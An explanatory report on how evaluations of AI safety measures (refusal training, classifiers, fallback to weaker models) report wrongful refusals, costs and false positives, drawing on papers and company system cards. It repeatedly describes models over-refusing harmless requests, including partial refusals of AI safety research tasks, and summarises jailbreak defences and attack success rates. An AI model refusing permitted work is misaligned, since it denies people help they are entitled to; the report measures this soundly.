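# How evaluations of AI safety interventions report harms, costs and false positives

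## What are AI safety interventions, and what can an evaluation of one measure?

A safety intervention is a measure that a developer adds to an AI model, or to the product around it, to prevent harmful use or harmful output. The models here are large language models, which are programs that answer written requests, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. A model that can help a pharmacist with a drug interaction may also be able to help a poisoner, and developers have several ways to make such misuse harder. They train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. They run classifiers, which are separate programs that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Some also use fallback, in which the system sends a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. All of these measures let some harmful requests through and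 stop some harmless ones.

In evaluations of these measures, "harm" can therefore mean either harm that the intervention prevents, such as a poisoning that never happens because the model withheld the recipe, or harm that the intervention causes, which medicine calls an adverse effect. Most writing on AI safety uses the first sense. This report is mainly about the harm that interventions cause and how evaluators report it.

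People disagree about whether a wrongful refusal counts as harm. *XSTest* (2023), a set of harmless test questions that sound dangerous, argues that exaggerated caution makes a model less useful but "does not obviously cause harm itself". That is easier to accept for a chat than for automated work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) examines biological research pipelines in which a language model runs structure prediction, sequence design and simulation in sequence, and a refusal at any step ends the whole run. Interventions can also do damage in other ways, but wrongful refusals are the adverse effect that evaluators measure most readily.

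### Refusal training

The simplest form of refusal training teaches a model to imitate example answers. The developer pairs harmful prompts with polite refusals, mixes these pairs into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and adjusts the model until it reproduces the answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used this method on three small open models, with 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusal pairs. Afterwards, the two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic prompts and the smallest refused more than 75%. The training also raised the refusal rate above 20% for prompts that only looked toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question about stopping a program.

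The reason lies in how training spreads from one prompt to another. If the developer trains the model to give answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability of the same answer to a different prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts:

ΔP(*y* | *x′*) ∝ K(*x′*, *x*)

K measures how far two prompts depend on the same internal parameters of the model, so that a change made for one also affects the other. It has little to do with how similar a human reader would judge their meanings to be. Lu and colleagues found that K between toxic and toxic-looking prompts was high throughout training, and ordinary training did nothing to lower it. Teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts therefore also made it more likely to refuse toxic-looking ones. The effect temporarily spread to an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, with the probability of refusal reaching about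 10% in the early and middle phases. They measured K on only 25 prompts of each kind, so the result explains the direction of the error better than its size.

With refusal training, the model itself makes the mistake as it composes its answer, and the wording of a request can be enough to cause it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the blunter one. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent.

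OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer gets a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful, so the model learns to offer general guidance where details would be dangerous. This is probably better for users, but it makes evaluation harder because a partial answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped on the riskiest group of prompts in the study, and a yes-or-no count of refusals misses that behaviour.

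### Classifiers

A classifier works from outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's design, which has two. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once this estimate passes a fixed threshold. Both classifiers are language models, trained on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

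A harmless request can therefore be blocked before the model writes anything, or partway through its reply. The output classifier predicts how a text will end and stops it if a single score exceeds the threshold, so a long harmless answer has more chances to be stopped than a short one. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block requests for coded or disguised answers, so it could plausibly block a harmless puzzle in cipher.

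When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, safety checks can cover that reasoning too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails, meaning classifiers or rule sets whose labels decide what the system blocks, on prompts, reasoning and final answers. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4 mostly let unsafe text pass. Part of such a difference can come from the operating point, the threshold at which someone chooses to run a classifier. Lowering the threshold makes the same classifier catch more harm, but also block more harmless requests.

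Some developers intentionally block some benign requests. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 deliberately conservative. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and later narrowed the classifier. The narrower version still blocks a band of very likely benign requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. False positives in that band result from policy, so debugging would not remove them.

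### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to another model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came with monitors that passed high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rules vary by topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request to Opus 5.5 for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weak points) may go to Opus 4.8, and dual-use questions in virology, where the same knowledge serves both good and harmful ends, go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning and does not pass them to another model.

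The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Something the user didn't type can trigger the switch, because the checks cover all of the model's input, including files, web search results and stored memory. A harmless question about a long document can trigger it because of one paragraph that somebody else wrote.

Fallback only partly makes up for a wrongful stop. The user gets an answer, but it may be a worse one, and a count of refusals may not include the event. Fallback happens by default in Anthropic's apps, but programmers who use the model through its API, the interface for other software, must set it up themselves or they receive a stopped response.

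### Four things an evaluation can report

An evaluation of any of these measures can report harm averted, wrongful refusals, other costs, and the context in which all of this happened.

Harm averted is the hardest to observe, since nobody can count poisonings that did not occur, so evaluators count the harmful answers a model withholds. Sharma and colleagues report that their model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts built to get around safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusal rates do not directly measure real-world harm, so the researchers have to argue for the connection. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with most steps of a complex process, so the attacks that matter most are "universal" ones, which work on nearly every question in a field.

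Wrongful refusals, also called over-refusals, are harmless requests that the model or the system around it turns away. Other drawbacks affect all users, including those whose requests are never blocked. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7%. According to an OpenAI help page on GPT-5.6, extra safety checks can slow responses, and after many risky-looking requests they may temporarily run on everything an account sends. Interventions can also reduce a system's abilities. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or handed them to a weaker model.

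Results depend on context, meaning who is using the system, for what, and under which settings. A system can treat the same prompt differently depending on the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that accounts the company rates as higher risk face a stricter refusal boundary, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme that gives vetted users more of the model's abilities.

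A model's refusal rate can change with its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, even when the user stays the same. Weidener and colleagues re-ran 36 of their prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies, depending on the model. The sample is small, but changes that large make a refusal rate nearly meaningless if the evaluator doesn't report the system prompt.

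### One table and the rates that come from it

Most of the numbers in this field come from a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix. Suppose an evaluator sends a classifier 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the classifier flags 450 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
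| Harmless prompts | 25 (false positives) | 475 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

Each rate is one cell or total of this table divided by another. The last column below gives the same rates for a system that flags every prompt.

| Rate | Definition | This classifier | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | flagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 100% |
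| False positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 25 ÷ 500 = 5% | 100% |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all prompts | 475 ÷ 1,000 = 47.5% | 100% |
| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flagged | 450 ÷ 475 = 94.7% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer ÷ all harmful attempts | at most 50 ÷ 500 = 10% | 0% |

Unlike precision and the flag rate, the true and false positive rates do not depend on how many harmful prompts the evaluator included, because each is calculated from a single row of the table. Half of the prompts in this test are harmful, and precision would be lower if harmful requests were rare.

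The attack success rate is "at most" 10% because the model can still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the classifier. If refusal training makes it decline 20 of the 50 harmful prompts that got through, 30 succeed and the rate is 6%. The model can also refuse harmless prompts, which are in the bottom row. If it refuses 10 of the 475 that the classifier passed, the whole system has wrongly refused 35 of 500, or 7%, although the classifier's false positive rate is still 5%.

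A detector's false positive rate can be far lower than the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that switches on a refusal mechanism inside a model. On the open model RWKV-6, the detector fired on none of 100 harmless but provocative prompts, a false positive rate of zero, but the model refused 32% of them with or without the mechanism.

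### Why one number is not enough

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but it is useless. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives this as the reason for measuring over-refusal at the same settings that produced its attack results. A false positive rate can also mislead when reported alone, because a classifier that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

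*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80% and 0.16% respectively. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.032). Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the two language models that graded the answers often disagreed about which ones were unsafe. Even so, nobody could have worked out one of Airavata's error rates from the other.

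A common remedy is to combine the two rates into one number, such as Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is 0.85 for the classifier in the table and zero for a system that flags everything or nothing. Weidener and colleagues used it to compare 19 models on biology prompts of increasing risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by how often it refused.

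J still depends on who labeled the requests. One evaluation's riskiest tier includes a request to design a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, and a model scores well by refusing it, even though such a protein could also be the start of an antidote.

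## Do research papers report the costs of the interventions they propose?

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on refusal training, classifiers or jailbreak defences report wrongful refusals, lost usefulness, computing cost or other harms. Researchers have complained about gaps without measuring them. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) states that nobody had systematically evaluated the trade-offs between safety, usefulness and usability in guardrail design. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compares guardrails, notes that some papers test on only a small amount of data. The closest thing to a count is a review of safety benchmarks, the shared test sets used to score models.

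### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and of papers from the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read the abstracts and kept English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark.

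The team coded the benchmarks in batches, recording which risks each one tests, how it turns results into numbers and how it relates those numbers to the real world. Two members first labelled ten items independently and discussed every disagreement. All the authors then divided the work, and a second person checked each label. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, but it continued to 210 to make sure.

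Stopping at that point is a sensible way to find which kinds of flaw exist, but it is a weaker basis for percentages, because a batch with no new kind of flaw can still change how common an old one looks. The review also defines safety broadly enough to include tests of bias and privacy, many of which have little to do with refusals.

Yu and colleagues name three limitations, including narrow coverage and crude measurement of risk. Of the benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, such as jailbreaks from a fixed list of prompts. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a vague hint and a complete recipe can count the same. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels they use.

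The remaining limitation is that benchmark scores measure harm only indirectly. Designers turn the idea of safety into a set of prompts and the model's answers into a score, and they seldom check that score against anything outside the test. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, but users' exposure to harm may not have halved, because nobody has established how the scale relates to it. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) also test single, isolated exchanges, although the harms often depend on context and on a longer interaction.

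The review proposes approximating real harm more closely by combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often the dangerous kind of request occurs in real use. In the team's calculations, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk. One worked example estimates an annual liability on the order of $10,000 for a medium-sized platform, but this figure depends on assumptions about how severe each failure is, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of risk. Yu and colleagues also recommend sampling real conversations and asking affected people whether the test scenarios match harms they experience.

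The same gap exists for the harm that interventions cause. A refused test question represents a user who didn't get help, but the score doesn't measure how often real users ask such questions or how much a refusal harms them. The review coded benchmarks, not interventions, so it can't show how many papers proposing safeguards measure wrongful refusals at all.

### Ten papers that propose or test an intervention

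Two of the ten papers below concern training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied which part of a training answer teaches a model to over-refuse. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics.

Other papers propose methods that act on the model as it writes. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dampens the model's internal updates when its attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words, becomes unusually diffuse. *DETAM* (2025) modifies attention directly. *EmoRSS* (2026) is meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests because the requests are worded emotionally. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* presents the detector described earlier, which switches on a refusal mechanism.

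The sample also includes checks on a model's inputs or outputs. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, insert punctuation into every prompt to break up the wording that jailbreaks rely on. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) introduces ReFuse, a detector that combines a prompt score with a response score. *DoubtProbe* (2026) proposes a jailbreak defence that needs no access to the model's internals. *GuardReasoner* (2025) proposes a guardrail that reasons before it labels a text.

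The table is an illustrative sample, not an estimate of how common each practice is. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry, so the paper may still report the item.

| Paper | Harmful requests | Wrongful refusals | Harmless test set and size | Computing cost | Uncertainty | By user or language | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Yes | Yes | XSTest, OKTest; sizes not in main text | Not in main text | Judge's agreement with people | Not in main text | Not in main text |
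| López-Ávila and colleagues | Yes | Yes | XSTest, 250; political prompts, 1,539 | Training hardware | — | — | Policy for one topic |
| Dang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | XSTest, 250; OKTest, 300 | "Modest" | — | — | — |
| *DETAM* | Yes | Yes | XSTest, OR-Bench | — | — | — | — |
| *EmoRSS* | Yes | Yes | Emotional requests, 128 annotated per model | — | — | — | — |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Yes | Yes | Provocative prompts | — | Interval, three runs | — | — |
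| Reš and colleagues | Yes, scored 0–10 | Answer score instead | Quora questions, 1,120 | No measured runtime | Judge's agreement with people | No | Filter in front of a closed model |
| *Beyond the Prompt* | Yes | Yes | XSTest | — | — | — | — |
| *DoubtProbe* | Yes | Yes | Several sets | Delay | — | — | — |
| *GuardReasoner* | F1 score | Only within F1 | — | Training memory and GPU hours | — | — | — |

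All ten papers measure how well the intervention handles harmful requests, and most also give a figure for wrongful refusals. *Safety for Whom?* shows why the second figure matters. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful political prompts. The average share of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers call the result a "blunt refusal machine", but without the XSTest figure the training would look almost completely successful.

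They also built pairs of political prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on these pairs cut refusals of the answerable prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Standard tests of ability don't reveal over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* tested two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, which add safety instructions or a protective text to the prompt. With either one, the model refused on average fewer than 1% of questions on reasoning, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, its refusal rate was 8.34 percentage points higher with Self-Reminder than without a defence, and 16.11 points higher with RPO. The paper's own defence, ReFuse, raised the rate from 12.22% to 15.56%.

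XSTest is small, though, and half of the papers in the table rely on it. If a model refuses 12% of 250 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, larger than ReFuse's 3.34-point increase. Comparing two systems on the same prompts may narrow the margin, but a reader can't tell by how much without the prompt-by-prompt results. Different test sets can also give the same model quite different over-refusal scores.

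Papers report computing overhead in units that can't be converted into one another. *GuardReasoner* reports 30.5 GPU-hours for the two training stages of its 8-billion-parameter version, against 21.3 for a baseline. Training happens once, but the delay that *DoubtProbe* measures affects users on every request. *DoubtProbe* lists this delay separately for harmless and harmful requests, which is useful because slowing down attackers hardly matters. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* records model size and, for guardrails built on language models, how many extra model runs each one needs.

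### Costs reduced to one score

Some papers measure usefulness with a single benchmark score. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 15 defences and combinations of them against 19 attacks. They define usefulness as a model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges whether the model's answers to normal instructions are better than a reference model's. They weigh this score against attack success and memory use. A single score makes such a broad comparison manageable, but a defence could score well and still refuse many harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Self-Reminder and RPO did on ordinary tests. For this reason, *DETAM* calls its own test of general instruction-following insufficient and adds XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that look toxic.

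F1, the measure in *GuardReasoner*, hides wrongful refusals in another way. It merges precision and the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The example classifier in the previous section has an F1 of 92.3%. A classifier that caught all 500 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 83 of the 500 harmless ones would have the same F1, but its false positive rate would be 16.6% instead of 5%.

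Reš and colleagues combine an intervention's benefit and cost into one score. A language model grades every answer from 0 to 10, and they add the fall in the average score on harmful prompts to the change in the average score on harmless ones. They acknowledge that the equal weighting is a convention and publish the two parts separately, which is more informative. Meta's Llama Guard cut the harm score furthest, from 6.65 to 1.30, but the score for harmless Quora questions fell from 8.62 to 1.10. Such a large fall on ordinary questions may point to a problem in the set-up. Reš and colleagues warn that thresholds and their own implementation may explain it, and they left an analysis of the rejected questions for later.

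Reporting only average harm scores can also hide harm that a defence adds. In the same experiment, a defence called RA-LLM, which drops random parts of the prompt, lowered the average score from 6.65 to 5.52. But the share of answers scoring 8 to 10, the most harmful band, rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. Goal Prioritization, which instructs the model to put safety first, also lowered the average modestly but raised that share to 54.8%.

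Refusal rates can miss unhelpful answers. For *EmoRSS*, annotators checked whether each model's answers dealt with 128 harmless emotional requests. Llama-3.1-8B dealt with 98 of them before the intervention and 112 after it. Some of the failures contained no refusal, because the model acknowledged the user's feelings but did not help. *EmoRSS* also reports a loss of safety on the other model, Qwen3-8B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%.

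Researchers also differ in how they measure attack success, which readers weigh against these costs. Some average over all attempts, while others count a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. Under the second rule, more attempts produce a higher success rate. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the open model Vicuna and succeeded on 58% of goals with five attempts each and 98% with 80. Two papers that use different rules can therefore give different impressions of whether the same defence provides enough protection to justify its costs.

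### What the papers leave out

The most noticeable gap is in reporting uncertainty. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* is the only paper in the table with a confirmed interval on its main result, an attack success rate of 3.3% (2.2% to 5.1%) over three runs. The choice of judge also made a large difference to the attack success rate it measured without the defence, which was 96.0% with one language model from outside the tested family as the judge and 78.0% with another. With the defence, the rates were 1.5% and 2.0%.

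Reš and colleagues compared their judge with five human raters and found that its scores differed from the human consensus by 1.42 points on average. The defence lowered the score for harmless answers by only 0.27 points. Averaging over thousands of answers removes much of the random error, but it would not remove a systematic error, such as one that arose if the inserted punctuation affected the judge's scores. Reš and colleagues say they did not control for that possibility.

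No paper in the table has a confirmed breakdown by user group or language. *EmoRSS* comes closest because it tests people's emotional wording, but that describes the request more than the person. No entry records results from live use either. López-Ávila and colleagues treat deployment as a policy question, since a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different limits on the same topic, but they test their limits on generated prompts.

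Leaving out harmless prompts altogether does the most damage. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, lists mistakes its researchers found in evaluation methods, including their own. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful prompts, which two competing explanations predicted equally well, and only harmless prompts could distinguish between them. On harmless plain-text prompts, a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks wrongly reported jailbreaks in 61% to 70% of cases. Six of the listed mistakes made models look safer than the evidence warranted.

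### The reasons authors give

A paper that asks a narrow question can reasonably leave some costs out. Kim and Kim compared training answers that open with a stock refusal and then explain it with answers that contain only the explanation, keeping the requests and explanations as similar as possible. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after the first kind of training and 71% after the second. They don't report running costs in their main text, which is fair because the experiment changes the wording of 256 training examples and adds nothing that must run when someone uses the model. They did test for plausible side effects, using six tests of ability and four jailbreak-style sets, and found no consistent loss. However, compliance on one set of harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6%.

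Limited resources are another common explanation for narrow testing. Kim and Kim cite them as the reason they tested no model above 80 billion parameters. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that it tests only models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, uses mostly English test sets, and relies partly on a language model as judge. Large models are expensive to run, so limiting model size is reasonable if the conclusions apply only to the sizes tested.

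The same excuse does not justify omitting a small set of harmless test prompts. Reš and colleagues list the absence of XSTest and OR-Bench as a limitation, but they had already graded 849,321 answers to harmful prompts for each defence setting. Running XSTest's 250 harmless prompts on all 33 of their models would have added 8,250 answers per setting, or about 1%. They have a better argument for leaving usefulness out of the automatic search that designed their defence, since including it would have required a second round of model runs at every step. They measured usefulness afterwards, on the Quora questions.

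Some authors argue that a cost is zero by design. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* never fired on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness, so the paper concludes that the model's abilities are unchanged "by construction". That conclusion holds for prompts on which the detector doesn't fire, but it doesn't cover the computing power the detector uses or harmless requests unlike those in the tests. An earlier version fired on 78% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template, and this fell to zero only after the researchers added harder harmless examples to its training.

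Common practice is a weaker reason for leaving out a test. Reš and colleagues tested only attackers who do not know about the defence, and they point out that most work on similar defences does the same. They therefore claim no protection against attackers who adapt. But if attackers do adapt, the benefit shrinks while the burden on harmless users stays the same, so comparing the two makes the defence look better than it is.

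Academic researchers also have a fair reason for saying little about live use, because they rarely have the data. Yu and colleagues recommend sampling real conversations but acknowledge that privacy and limited transparency make this difficult. AI companies have records of the conversations in their own products.

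## What do AI companies publish about wrongful refusals?

Companies that release large language models usually publish a system card with each one, describing what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Companies can also revise a card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and within four weeks it had corrected some of the health scores and added results for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google, Meta and xAI publish similar documents, but readers can't infer what those contain from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

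Anthropic and OpenAI both publish over-refusal rates. Most of these rates describe the model by itself, without classifiers.

### Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic measures over-refusal with single prompts on sensitive subjects that the model ought to answer. The prompts cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model declines to engage with. Anthropic also tests harmful prompts in the same areas and languages, and reports the share of answers that did not help with the harm. It ran both sets through the API without a system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer app.

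| Model | Harmful prompts answered safely, API | Harmful prompts answered safely, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.49% (±0.07) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available there | 0.03% (±0.02) | not available there |
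| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% (±0.04) | 0.55% (±0.06) |

The system prompt has a large effect. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless prompts through the API without it and 0.47% on claude.ai with it, while its unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 3.66% to 1.46%. Some of the change may come from "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers), because Opus 5 always thinks on claude.ai, whereas the API figures pool runs with and without thinking. The API refusal rates of Opus 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are far apart, but their rates on claude.ai are almost the same. Anthropic calls Opus 5's result the strongest on claude.ai among these models, but its rate is only 0.08 percentage points lower than Opus 4.8's. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.10 points, so the two could easily be equal.

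The results table gives a margin for each rate but no number of prompts. A reader can estimate the number if the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, using

*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the rate and *m* the margin. For Opus 4.8 on the API this gives about 84,000 answers, and for Sonnet 5 about 90,000. Opus 5's rate of 0.09% would then come from roughly 75 refusals. The margin covers only the luck of the draw within this set of prompts. It would not reveal that the prompts were too easy, or unlike what people ask.

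Anthropic also gives separate rates for some topics. On the API, Opus 5 refused 0.15% of harmless prompts about child safety, 0.09% about suicide and self-harm, and 0.01% about disordered eating. On claude.ai, the rate for suicide and self-harm was higher, at 0.45%, but the model also answered 100% of risky prompts safely, compared with 99.28% on the API. The rates pool all seven languages, which could hide differences between them. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, a model that refused 0.6% of harmless prompts in Hindi and none in the other six languages would score 0.09% overall.

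These figures for Opus 5 exclude the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. The same evidently holds for Fable 5, which has the lowest API rate in the table even though its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An over-refusal rate for the model alone would be much the same for both, but a biologist could find them very different to use.

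### What a small difference can show

These rates have been low for some time. According to second-hand accounts of Anthropic's 2025 cards, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% of harmless requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%. By the same accounts, Opus 4.5 refused more when it used extended thinking, and its wrongful refusals clustered in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.1 describes a test much like the current one, with one response per request and harmless requests that touch on sensitive areas.

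A gap between refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.13% can be real. It exceeds the 95% margin of error once each model has answered about 11,000 prompts, and Anthropic's recent tests appear to be several times larger than that. With 1,000 prompts, each model would be expected to refuse about once or not at all, which is too few refusals for a useful comparison.

A real gap may still be too small for anyone to notice. Going from 0.05% to 0.23% means 18 more refusals per 10,000 sensitive prompts. If those refusals are spread evenly across topics, hardly any user will encounter one. But if they cluster in chemistry and cybersecurity, as they reportedly did for Opus 4.5, people who work in those fields will encounter them often, and the overall rate is a poor guide to how often.

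Comparing rates from different cards is even riskier, because the tests change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced new, harder safeguard tests, and Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates. The rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.09% for Opus 5 therefore don't show that over-refusal fell. Comparing rates within one table is much safer, since Anthropic reports them for the same languages and settings.

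### Cybersecurity

The overall rates are so close to zero that any trade-off is hard to see, but a harder test in one field can show it. On cybersecurity test cases in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Malicious and legitimate requests are hard to tell apart in security work because people fixing a program and people attacking it both start by looking for flaws.

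With Opus 5, Anthropic tried to reduce wrongful refusals by changing the rules for its classifiers. The new classifiers block the same kinds of exchange as Fable 5's, except that they let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. They still block the same search in compiled binaries (programs in the form that a computer runs), because attackers often have no access to the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, so these false positives are deliberate.

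Anthropic tested the new rules on two samples of real traffic. For the first, its linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) picked out vulnerability-discovery requests, and a language model graded them. For the second, a language model searched general cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and selected the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching a known flaw or responding to an incident. Opus 5 blocked significantly less of this defensive work than Fable 5 did, and its classifiers caught nearly as much harmful activity. Anthropic shows the block rates in charts, but the accompanying text gives neither the rates nor the number of sessions.

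These samples are closer to real use than invented prompts, but sessions that a grader considers purely defensive are probably the easiest harmless ones to recognise. Wrongful blocks seem most likely when the work is partly offensive, such as when a security engineer attacks a company's system to fix it.

### Longer tasks and fallback

An agent can also refuse in the middle of a long task, which single prompts cannot test. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit partly tests for this. In about 3,200 sessions per model, an investigator model sets up a scenario and plays the user, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dozen traits. These include over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing requests that would not, on balance, be likely to cause harm. Opus 5 over-refused less than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and slightly more than Mythos 5.

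The audit produces scores on a ten-point scale, not rates. Anthropic judges every session on nearly every trait, relevant or not, so the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5, the only model that did better than Opus 5, was the judge and so graded its own behaviour.

An outside test gave a much higher figure than the 0.09%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the test used longer tasks on a narrower subject and counted partial refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5, without any classifiers, on AI safety research tasks. The model never refused a task completely, but it partially refused in 11.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for Opus 4.8, 7.2% for Mythos 5 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. The institute regards these numbers as broadly similar.

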